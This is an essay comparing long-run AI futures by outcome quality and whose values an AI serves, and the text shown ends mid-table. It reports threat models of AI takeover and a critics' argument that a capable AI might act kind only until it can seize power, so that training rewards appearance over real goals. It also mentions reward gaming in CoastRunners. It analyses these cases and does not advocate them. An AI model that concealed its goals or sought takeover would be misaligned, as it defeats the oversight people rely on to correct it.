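Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger quantified the gap in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger defined seven grades of outcome and asked Soares how likely each would be under each of four holders of power. The grades apply to all of the universe that life from Earth could reach before meeting a physical limit or the defended borders of an alien civilisation.

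- **Strong Utopia:** the future achieves at least 95% of its potential value.
- **Weak Utopia:** it loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans, who have more fulfilling lives and far fewer senseless misfortunes.
- **Pretty Good:** it falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
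- **Conscious Meh:** it is worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, and it contains a lot of conscious experience.
- **Unconscious Meh:** it has the same range of value, with little or no conscious experience.
- **Weak Dystopia:** it is worse than an empty universe.
- **Strong Dystopia:** it is about as bad as physics allows.

The first holder of power is humanity with a superintelligence that it has successfully aimed at what people would ideally want. The second is humanity without superintelligence, which Soares considers unrealistic but includes for comparison. The third is a random alien species that has aligned its own AI and arrives tomorrow to take over. The fourth is a human-built superintelligence that isn't aligned with what people would ideally want.

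Soares gave his answers as odds, which the table converts into rounded percentages. An entry of "~0" means less than 0.5%. He called the odds very rough, unstable and off the cuff, and they don't come from a quantitative model.

| Who holds power | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia | Strong Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | Nearly 100% | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
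| Humans without superintelligence | 3% | 15% | 21% | 15% | 42% | 3% | ~0 |
| Aliens with aligned superintelligence | 1% | 1% | 43% | 22% | 27% | 5% | ~0 |
| Misaligned AI | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 10% | 90% | ~0 | ~0 |

The first row is nearly true by definition, since it assumes that people have solved every problem in aiming the AI at what they would ideally want. This standard resembles extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and reflected together. It is much more demanding than requiring the AI to serve some human principal. Taken literally, the definitions would count a superintelligence that faithfully served a cruel dictator as misaligned, even though Soares's discussion of misaligned AI is about machines with goals of their own.

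Soares is less pessimistic about humans than the second row suggests. He thinks humans without superintelligence would have a 50% chance of being overpowered by evolved aliens and a 30% chance of losing to a misaligned AI that aliens had built. Losing to such an AI accounts for about 27 of the 42 percentage points for Unconscious Meh. If nobody overpowered them, he would give humans about an 82% chance of reaching one of the two utopias, mostly the weaker one.

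Soares puts almost no probability on dystopia under a misaligned AI. He reasons that conscious experience can be much better or much worse than its absence, and that an AI built with anything like current methods probably wouldn't have goals involving consciousness. He expects the very worst outcomes, like the best ones, to be more likely under conscious aliens, whose goals would probably concern consciousness in some way. So he thinks success or failure at alignment mainly determines whether the universe will be magnificent or worthless.

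Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because, like humans, they evolved, so they are more likely to care about something people would recognise. This comparison depends on how evolved minds tend to turn out, and Soares admits that it is hard to be confident about that when humans are the only technologically advanced example we have.

### Partial alignment

Developers might also get an AI's goals partly right. By Soares's definition, an AI whose goals narrowly missed what people would ideally want would still be misaligned. Yet he gives misaligned AI almost no chance of producing even a Pretty Good outcome, so he must think either that near misses are very unlikely or that they are about as bad as complete failures. Yudkowsky's argument supports the second view, but only for some kinds of near miss.

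In Yudkowsky's examples, the AI's values leave out part of human values. *On the fragility of values* instead considers an AI that has all of human values plus an extra goal. Let U be a complete and correct statement of human values, and W some other goal. Suppose that the best and worst outcomes for W differ by only one unit. An AI that maximises W + U would never sacrifice more than one unit of U, because no gain in W could make up for it. If one unit is small compared with everything at stake in U, the result will be good. On this argument, human values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, and the danger is in spelling them out wrongly.

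If the extra goal has no such limit, the outcome depends on whether the benefits of additional resources diminish. Suppose an AI divides the reachable universe between paperclips and people, and *s* is the share that people receive. If it maximises (1 − *s*) + 0.01*s*, people get nothing, because each galaxy adds more to the total when used for paperclips. If it maximises (1 − *s*) + 0.01 ln *s*, the first resources given to people matter far more than later ones, and the best choice is *s* = 0.01. People would lose 99% of the reachable universe but keep an enormous number of galaxies. This simple illustration assumes that the AI has a correct idea of what is good for people, which Yudkowsky expects it to lack.

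An AI with a faulty idea of what is good for people could be worse than one with no concern for them. In the comments on the five worlds, a reader, Christopher, proposed a sixth, Suffocalypse, in which developers make an AI care enough about humans to keep them alive but run it before they have finished aligning it. It might keep people drugged in tiny cages, or make them fight in a boxing ring forever. These futures would probably fall among Soares's dystopias. If so, moving an AI's goals closer to human values won't always improve the outcome, and the worst results may come from AIs whose goals are close enough to human values to require living people but not to ensure they are treated well.

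Others doubted that the outcomes would be so extreme. Another commenter, Malcolm S, plotted the five worlds by how much AI changes civilisation and how good the change is. The worlds with the largest changes were either very good or very bad. He thought the missing case, an enormous change that is a complex mixture of good and bad, was increasingly plausible. Aaronson pointed out that the original post already allows one person's Futurama to be another's AI-Dystopia, but Malcolm S answered that this covers only moderate change. Aaronson also suggested to a different commenter that the worlds are points on a continuum, with Singularia as an extreme form of Futurama and Paperclipalypse as an extreme form of AI-Dystopia.

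That continuum weakens the idea that alignment divides the future cleanly in two. It weakens the argument for a large gap less, since the two ends can be very far apart even if many futures lie between them. How many futures lie in between depends largely on which errors developers tend to make, and neither Yudkowsky's examples nor Soares's guesses measure that.

### Whether a misaligned AI's future could be good

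Isaac Grosof, commenting on the five worlds, didn't think the difference between Singularia and Paperclipalypse should depend on how humans fare. He would call a future good if some kind of beings led interesting and joyful lives, even if none of them were human. The same consideration separates the better and worse versions of Tegmark's descendants scenario.

Yudkowsky shares the hope for strange civilisations that people could barely understand, but he thinks that hope is a reason to care about alignment. The wish for a varied universe full of other minds is a human value, and a paperclip maximiser wouldn't have it. He argues that if nothing with that wish influences the future, nothing will work to bring such a universe about.

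Soares adds that a powerful AI might not be conscious. He imagines a time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe unless it ends up full of paperclips. The only future that survives is one in which machinery makes and defends paperclips, although the time machine doesn't think. Nobody could build this device, but Soares uses it to argue that something can steer the world very effectively without experiencing anything. The example shows that this is conceivable but gives little indication of how often real AIs would be unconscious. Soares's 90% for Unconscious Meh depends partly on views about consciousness that he doesn't set out in full.

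In 2018, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that he would rather hand them the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. His main example was a civilisation that had evolved inside a computer simulation of Earth. He guessed that the moral worth of unaligned AIs might recover 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, but said that more thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

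Christiano separates what an AI wants from whether it can suffer or enjoy its life. He thinks its preferences matter more for the long-run future because they determine what it builds. Depending on those preferences, an AI might fill the universe with happy people or with worthless things, whether or not it is conscious itself.

Soares's misaligned AI comes from something like current training methods. Christiano's example comes from evolution, which makes it more like Soares's aliens, and Soares gives those about a 45% chance of an outcome that is Pretty Good or better. Their views are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, although Soares advises against making AI by a more evolution-like process, since he expects even random aliens to do much worse than humans. Even if a simulated civilisation were a good successor only because its values resembled ours, it would not necessarily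 be aligned under Christiano's narrow definition, since it could have admirable values without trying to do what any human wanted.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more sceptical that aligned futures are worth far more than unaligned ones. It argues that people often place a low value on unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or assume that an AI will have alien or random preferences without extraordinary alignment efforts. This applies Aaronson's objection about random minds to moral worth. If AIs trained on human culture tend to pick up some human concerns, their futures could be worth something even if the AIs serve nobody. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to doubt that a few such concerns would be enough, and neither side has shown which concerns an AI would pick up.

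AIs might also matter morally in futures where alignment succeeds. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both the threat of unaligned AIs and the mistreatment of AIs. An AI might serve people faithfully because its makers had done something to it that would be wrong to do to a person. If most future minds were AIs like this, the world could be bad overall even if it were good for every human.

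## Whose values an aligned AI serves

If developers build a superintelligence that reliably does what some human principal wants, much depends on who the principal is and which of the principal's wants it acts on. People give orders they don't mean and pursue things they later regret. A ruler might order a massacre in anger and be horrified by it a year later. An AI that followed his orders would carry it out, while one that followed his considered wishes might refuse.

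### What an AI can be aligned to

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned to. The right-hand column of the table applies each to an invented case in which a man with a gambling problem tells his AI to place a bet.

| Aligned to | What the AI does | The gambler's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person says | Places the bet exactly as he typed it, including an extra zero |
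| Expressed intentions | What the person means | Places the bet he meant to place |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests he prefers | Offers him more bets, because he usually accepts |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if he were rational and informed | Places the bet only if he would still want it after understanding the odds |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Declines, and helps him stop gambling |
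| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Also considers the family whose savings he is betting |

An AI that takes instructions literally may do what people ask for instead of what they want, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI trained to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race. An AI that follows people's intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend harm. A very fast AI will also have to make decisions before any person has formed an intention about them.

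Preferences inferred from behaviour are unreliable because many goals could explain the same behaviour. Preferences may also come from addiction, malice or hardship. People with few opportunities, for example, sometimes learn to want less. Even with better information, a person can still want to hurt someone. An AI that served a person's interests rather than his preferences would not help him harm himself, but it might help him steal from others if he stood to benefit.

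Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with moral principles, which can combine obedience with limits. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to put into practice. It defines them more narrowly, as the criteria people use when making choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then identify a person's values by asking about choices they have made.

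Defining values more precisely doesn't settle whose values to use. Gabriel's six options mostly concern one person with one AI, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to assume a single operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and wellbeing of other people.

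The two questions are connected because the further down the table an AI sits, the less its user controls it. If the gambler's AI refuses his bet because of a principle its developer chose, the developer's values prevail over his on that point. The same would be true of a dictator whose AI refused to kill. So whoever sets the limits on an AI's obedience is partly its principal, even if someone else gives it orders every day.

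### Fair ways to choose the values

Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into the AI. People can reason well and still disagree about how to live, so even someone who had found the true theory would have no reliable way to convince everyone else. Building it into the AI anyway would impose it on them. To look for fair principles, Gabriel borrows three methods from political theory.

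One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already share, possibly for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights seem to work. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence, and so give an AI little guidance about what to do. Rights to healthcare or education would give it more, but fewer people agree on them.

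Gabriel also discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed on what those principles meant. More of the documents came from companies than from any other source, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

Another method comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks these people would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to want opportunities for human control and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this opposition to inequality would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's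 worst-off people.

The third method combines individual views, either by having an AI continuously add up people's preferences or by having people discuss and vote on the AI's basic principles. Economists have proved that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective one must violate at least one mild, reasonable condition. Voting has the advantage of showing that people endorsed the principles, but someone would still have to decide whether individuals or states vote.

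Gabriel doubts that developers can finish the technical work first and load any values they like later. Many AIs learn by maximising a numerical reward, which resembles the utilitarian aim of creating the most happiness overall. Making such an AI respect rights is harder, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would increase the total. A public vote for a rights-based AI might come too late if developers had already committed to a method that couldn't produce one.

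All three methods are about what would be fair, but they matter only if the people who control the AI agree to use them. To sort futures, we also need to consider what happens if they don't.

### A ruler, a company or a state

If the principal is one ruler, the future depends on that person's character more than any past society has depended on one person's. In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about how far the damage would spread. One reader expected it to be mostly local, because power-seeking people can have terrible goals for what happens around them but rarely care much about other galaxies. In that case, the places the ruler saw directly would be bad, but most of the universe could be pretty good.

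Another reader thought this was obviously wrong. The reader argued that many people have firm and sometimes ugly beliefs about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible would have reason to turn distant matter into stored energy for himself.

A third reader listed some comforting limits on human tyrants, who sleep, need other people's approval, can be killed, and eventually die and leave power to heirs who may be kinder. Someone replied that a ruler with advanced AI could escape most of these limits. That seems right about death and assassination, so the history of human tyrants is probably too optimistic a guide to such rulers.

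A small group offers somewhat more protection than a single ruler, since its members may restrain one another, but it can still treat everybody else as badly. If the group is a company, it may also have commercial reasons to serve people it doesn't care about. Those reasons have limits, as shown by the earlier example of a recommendation model that served its maker and polarised society. A company's AI could also please paying customers while doing little for people who can't pay.

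How a group gets its AI also matters. One LessWrong commenter worried about a laboratory that is cautious about using its own AI but fails to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who stole them would have to be able and willing to break into a large company, or perhaps the US government. The commenter thought the typical thief would do worse with the technology than the typical AI that took over. If security is good, the people in control are likely to be a better sample of humanity.

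A company or small group could also end up with most of the universe without conquering anyone. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, considers a rule that gives resources in space to whoever reaches them first. In the first period of settlement, people could claim nearly everything that anyone will ever be able to reach, so a few early claimants might own it permanently. Dividing the resources equally among everyone alive could also go wrong, because some owners would waste their share or use it to do harm.

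A state is a more promising choice for an AI to serve if it already has principles of justice that its citizens accept. Gabriel takes seriously the idea of aligning an AI with the principles of the society it operates in. People already judge algorithms by such principles. In the United States, for example, critics have argued that software for recommending parole departs from the idea of fairness underlying the criminal justice system.

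He gives three reasons why this isn't enough. First, a society may widely support oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, even decent societies come into conflict when their ideas of right and wrong differ. Third, AI may be a global technology that can't be divided neatly along national borders, as has largely been true of the internet.

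These problems get worse if one state's AI is much more powerful than everyone else's. Its citizens might live well under laws they helped make, while foreigners live under the same laws without a vote. A commenter on the LessWrong post wasn't confident that US government control of the world would be good. A state has one advantage over a ruler in that its values can change when its citizens' values do. It keeps this advantage only if the government can still lose an election after it has an AI that can do the work of its soldiers and officials.

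### Everyone alive

If the AI serves all living people, no part of humanity simply imposes its will on the rest. People would probably use their influence to end poverty and disease and to keep some control over their own lives. It is less clear whether they would agree on anything more ambitious.

This arrangement still leaves out everyone who isn't alive yet. Gabriel asks whether the interests of future people and of animals should count, and notes that people's concern for their descendants probably weakens over long periods. He also warns against tying AI too closely to current morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid social ranks. Often even the victims didn't see that these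 practices were wrong. If people in one of those societies had voted on the values of a superintelligence, they might have made slavery permanent.

### Humanity's extrapolated volition

One response is to have the AI act on what people would want after learning and reflecting more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but fail to give him what he wants. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition".

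In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. He says Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he became that person, his earlier plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition, although Fred wants to do it now.

Yudkowsky proposes that the first superintelligence should work this out for all of humanity, including how people would influence one another as they matured together. He describes three ways in which extrapolating someone's volition can become unreliable:

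- **Spread:** the result is unpredictable, because the person might develop in several different directions.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict one another. For example, someone might not want a banana after getting one, but complain about not having one otherwise.
- **Distance:** the result is hard to explain to the person as he is today. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

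The AI would act where people's extrapolated volitions agree, taking into account how strongly people want something as well as how many want it. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than making it happen. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky wouldn't want the AI to fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but he might want it to stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

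The resulting future might be ordinary at first. An AI that mostly prevented regrettable mistakes and left undecided questions open would resemble Bostrom's unobtrusive singleton. If humanity's volition turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

An AI meant to extrapolate what people would want may extrapolate something else. Yudkowsky points out that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't mean it extrapolates volition, and gives the example of a procedure that replaces a man named Fred with a potted plant and interprets the movement of its leaves. A real error would be harder to notice, because a correct result may also look strange to the people it is about. Yudkowsky would not trust a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks an AI needs different precautions,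 but a ruler with a superintelligence could easily claim to be following people's volition over their protests.

Gabriel connects extrapolated volition with the problems of combining many people's views. Someone has to decide how to weigh strong wishes against common ones and how far to extrapolate, and different decisions could produce different futures. The people who design the procedure would therefore have some influence over everything the AI did, even if they meant to serve everyone. Yudkowsky's proposal reduces their influence by letting the procedure rewrite itself if humanity would want that, but someone still has to write the first version.

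### Dystopias wanted by nobody, by a few or by most

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form, with little or no value. He divides these dystopias into three types by how many of the people living in them want them. This sorts bad futures by whose will prevails, regardless of how many powers there are or whether an AI is involved. The EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, summarises the three types and gives examples.

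In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and force everyone else to live under it. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional example, and North Korea is a real, local one suggested on the EA Forum. A superintelligence that served a cruel ruler, company or state would produce this kind of future.

An undesired dystopia is a society that nobody wants but that persists because people can't coordinate to end it. The blogger Scott Alexander invented an extreme example with two rules. The first is that everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. The second is that if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Each citizen hates the system but obeys it to stay alive. More realistically, each person may do best by using up a shared resource, even though everyone would be better off if they all held back.

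Undesired dystopias fit poorly into a scheme that sorts futures only by whom the AI serves. If every citizen in Alexander's example had a perfectly obedient AI, each AI might help its owner follow the rules, since breaking them would be fatal, and the shocks would continue. The prevailing arrangement would still reflect nobody's values, even though every AI was aligned with its owner.

In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have, but it lacks most of what matters. In the EA Forum's example, taken from Bostrom, people hand over more and more of their work to AIs or digital copies of minds, until only these remain. If they aren't conscious, there is nobody left whose life can go well or badly, even if the civilisation looks advanced and its inhabitants insist they are happy.

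If a world's inhabitants approve of it, we need some other standard to call it a dystopia, and moral theories disagree about what that standard should be. A classical utilitarian might call a world that permanently ruled out something far better a dystopia, even if everyone in it lived like the luckiest people today. People who care mainly about preventing suffering might see no catastrophe in a world without consciousness. Counting how many people want an arrangement can therefore show whose will prevails, but not whether the result is good.

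### Whether a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover

Enforced dystopias require people with bad values, which raises the question of whether people should be the ones we trust. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person or small group using AI to seize the world with an AI seizing it for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, but he presents the paper as a rough research note and is unsure of its conclusions.

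His case begins with the AIs of early 2025, when he was writing, which he found humble, cooperative and kind, whereas humans fall far short of their own moral standards. He attributes the difference to training. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and much of ordinary life still does. Developers reward AIs for pleasant and helpful behaviour, and they can watch an AI much more closely than a society can watch its members.

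Some experiments support a modest version of this. The discussion under an earlier version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, quotes several studies in which language models played economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time and human participants about 37%. Other models did less well. In a donation game played over generations of AIs, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o ended up refusing. The commenter who collected these results pointed out that the models had no money to gain or lose. The models are also old, and these small games are very different from ruling the world.

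Davidson next corrects for selection. Most AIs and most humans would never seize power, so the comparison should be between those that would. This could reverse the result. Suppose we score everyone's values on a bell curve, where higher is better. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AIs average 1, but their standard deviation is 2 because we know less about what they will want. Now suppose that only those who score below −1 seize power, which is about 16% of each group. The humans among them average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.1, so the AIs that seize power have worse values than the humans who do, even though AIs have better values on average.

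Davidson draws a similar picture but thinks it misleads, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative and correctable, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals. In the extreme case where the two failures were unrelated, the AIs that seized power in the example would still average 1.

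Selection also affects which humans would end up in power. Davidson expects a person who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and probably high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Such a person may be sadistic or vengeful, while an AI with alien goals would have no reason to be cruel. But some people are ruthless because it helps them get ahead, and they may behave better when they have nothing left to gain. Davidson also expects that an AI able to take over would be competent enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

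Davidson's main doubt is that future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as programming, which reward them for being productive and resourceful. An AI that valued only steady progress and well-organised code might fill the future with things nobody cares about. Davidson still expects some effects of training in helpfulness and honesty to survive, so he thinks an AI trained this way would waste much of the future but also create a lot of value.

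Commenters challenged nearly every step of the argument. Evhub accepted the conclusion for worlds where alignment is easy but rejected it for worlds where alignment is hard, because AIs in those worlds would be more likely to take over and more likely to have terrible goals when they did. Evhub thought that rewarding AIs for results, as developers had begun to do, would make alignment much harder. Another commenter replied that the training data would still matter more than the training method, so people could control an AI's values by controlling what it learned from.

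Other readers questioned the evidence from behaviour. One argued that Claude's kindness was a role it played because of its prompt and training, and that the AI behind the role could just as well play a villain. Someone answered that an AI playing one role in every relevant situation has become that character. But ruling the world would be unlike any situation in the AI's training, so its past behaviour may be weak evidence of how it would act then.

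A related and more serious objection is that a sufficiently capable AI with any long-term goal has a reason to behave well until it can take over, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it. Training would then reward good behaviour from AIs with very different goals. Davidson partly recognises the problem in his revised version, which changes "being" to "appearing" in the claim that AIs "are only ever rewarded for being nice and helpful". If his critics are right, kind behaviour in a highly capable AI gives almost no evidence about what it would do with absolute power.

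The readers also disagreed about whether a human with enough power would let humanity die out. One argued that almost no competent person wants human extinction, while many possible AI goals would lead to it. A second answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this, and that Hitler might have killed nearly everyone if he hadn't needed other people's cooperation. The first replied that most human desires, even cruel ones, involve other people, so a tyrant would keep some alive, and their descendants might one day recover. The second expected a tyrant to find AIs more entertaining and attractive companions than humans.

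This disagreement matters because which takeover is worse may depend on whether the outcome is judged by survival or by suffering. A human tyrant would more plausibly leave survivors than an AI would, which matters a lot if they could later recover, but is also more likely to torture people, a serious concern if some lives are worse than not existing. One commenter would rather die than live under some people's rule. Another concluded, with considerable uncertainty, that Davidson's own arguments suggest a human takeover would be better on average.

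The evidence in the note and its replies doesn't settle the ranking, but the objection that good behaviour may be strategic weakens the case for AI more than the case for humans.

### How much value a good human future could miss

A future under human control could also fall short without a tyrant. MacAskill argues that even a peaceful and prosperous future may achieve only a small part of what is possible. He divides the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving, *S*, is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would destroy almost all value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value is *S* × *F*.

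MacAskill's example uses numbers close to his own views, with survival (*S*) at 80% and flourishing (*F*) at 10%. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making flourishing perfect would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

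In general, the ratio between the two shortfalls is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*), which is greater than one whenever *S* is greater than *F*. The first three rows of the table are MacAskill's examples, and the last row swaps the numbers in the first.

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
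| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 10% | 80% | 72 points | 2 points | 1/36 |

Someone who thinks a misaligned AI will probably kill everyone, but that survivors would do well, should reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Soares comes close to this view, largely because his aligned superintelligence already pursues what people would ideally want. MacAskill's definition of survival also includes futures in which an AI serves a dictator or a short-sighted majority. Soares treats the question of whose values the AI serves as part of defining success, while MacAskill treats it as part of flourishing, so part of their disagreement is about where that question belongs.

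The formula also assumes that the future after an AI takeover would have roughly no value, which Davidson doubts. If catastrophes left 5% of the best feasible value on average, making survival certain would add only 1 percentage point in MacAskill's main example, and the ratio would double to 72.

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the low figure for flourishing in the essay *No Easy Eutopia*. They ask readers to imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people. War and pollution have ended, animals suffer very little, and people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. This world might still lose most of its potential value through a single mistake.

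The inhabitants of a post-superintelligence future might make moral mistakes, such as treating conscious digital minds as property. Giving such minds full voting rights could also be a disaster if human values matter in some special way and the digital minds soon outnumbered the humans. The inhabitants might fill the universe with blissful beings who know nothing and love nobody, even though knowledge and love matter too, or they might pursue knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. They might also stay in one solar system, although a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times as valuable.

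Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. With ten factors, a society that achieved 80% on each would get only about 11% of the possible value. They also argue that most plausible moral views, when stated precisely, count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, theirs applies to futures that most people would happily choose.

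People who hold what the essay calls easygoing liberalism disagree, because they think abundance and freedom are basically enough, whatever people do with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction over the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that this is a claim about which prospect is better, and that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf.

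The easygoing view is stronger than the 11% calculation suggests, because that calculation assumes the factors multiply. If goods add up instead, a society that does well on nine of them and fails on the tenth keeps most of the value. The model also leaves out the worst enforced dystopias, because multiplying factors between zero and one can't give a negative value. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a small share of the best feasible value need not mean a bleak life. Our own world without its pain and injustice might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but it would still be a very good place to live.

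MacAskill himself considers tractability the best argument against putting flourishing first. A large shortfall is a good reason to act only if people can reduce it, and he isn't sure they can. He favors aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and society makes its major decisions through careful reflection. He prefers this to choosing an ideal society now and building an AI to bring it about, because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like.

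## Same number of powers, opposite outcomes

In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle sorted governments by the number of rulers, much as people now sort futures by the number of superintelligences. He also sorted governments by whose benefit the rulers seek. Supreme power can belong to one person, a few or many. Aristotle called a constitution a true form if the rulers govern for the common interest and a perversion if they govern for their own, which gives six constitutions in all.

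| Who rules | For the common interest | For the rulers' own interest |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny |
| Few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Polity | Democracy |

Aristotle puts democracy in the bad column because he uses the word to mean rule by the poor for their own benefit. Polity is his name for government by the citizens at large for everyone's benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* traces the grid to Plato's *Statesman*.

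Aristotle explains what it means to rule for someone's benefit by comparing kinds of authority. A doctor treats patients for their own good, while a master rules a slave for the master's good and looks after the slave only because he would have nobody to rule if the slave died. Aristotle holds that a tyrant rules a whole political community the way a master rules slaves.

### Why Aristotle calls the number an accident

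In the next chapter, Aristotle finds a problem with the number of rulers, one of the two questions that seem to carry equal weight in the grid. Suppose the rich are the majority in a city and hold power. The city should be a democracy because the many rule, yet it is run by and for the rich. Or suppose the poor are a minority and rule because they are stronger. Adding wealth to the definitions doesn't help if they still include the number. If oligarchy means rule by a rich minority and democracy means rule by a poor majority, there is no name for either city's government.

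Aristotle concludes that the number of rulers is "an accident" that arises because the rich are few everywhere and the poor are many. The real difference between oligarchy and democracy is wealth and poverty. Where people rule because they are rich, the constitution is an oligarchy, however many rulers there are.

The same could be true of superintelligences. If every singleton anyone had seen served its own ends and every multipolar world served people, the number of powers would predict the outcome very well without causing it. Sorting by number would then misclassify a singleton that served people as badly as it misclassifies Aristotle's city with a rich majority.

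However, Aristotle applies this argument only to oligarchy and democracy, which both serve their rulers already. He never claims that the number of rulers is incidental among the true forms, and he gives a reason to think it matters there: one man or a few may excel in virtue, but a large number can hardly excel in every kind. Later he suggests, on the other side, that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few good ones, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. In both passages, the number matters because it affects how well the rulers are likely to rule.

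It is also unclear whose interest counts as common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars disagree about whether Aristotle meant the advantage of each individual citizen. Greek cities also tended to deny full citizenship to women, slaves and foreigners, so a city could be classed as good even though the common interest excluded much of its population. A superintelligence that faithfully serves one nation raises the same problem for everyone outside it.

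### Inoue's version for AI

Inoue applies Aristotle's grid to three futures, each of which can turn out well or badly. A singleton, meaning one superintelligence or the organisation that controls it, corresponds to rule by one. A multipolar world, in which several states or companies compete using their own superintelligences, corresponds to rule by the few. The ecosystem scenario, Inoue's term for a network in which AIs, people and companies depend on one another, corresponds to rule by the many.

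| Future | Turns out well if | Turns out badly if |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Alignment succeeds (philosopher king, monarchy) | Alignment fails (tyranny, possibly extinction) |
| Multipolar | The powers cooperate (aristocracy) | The powers compete destructively (oligarchy) |
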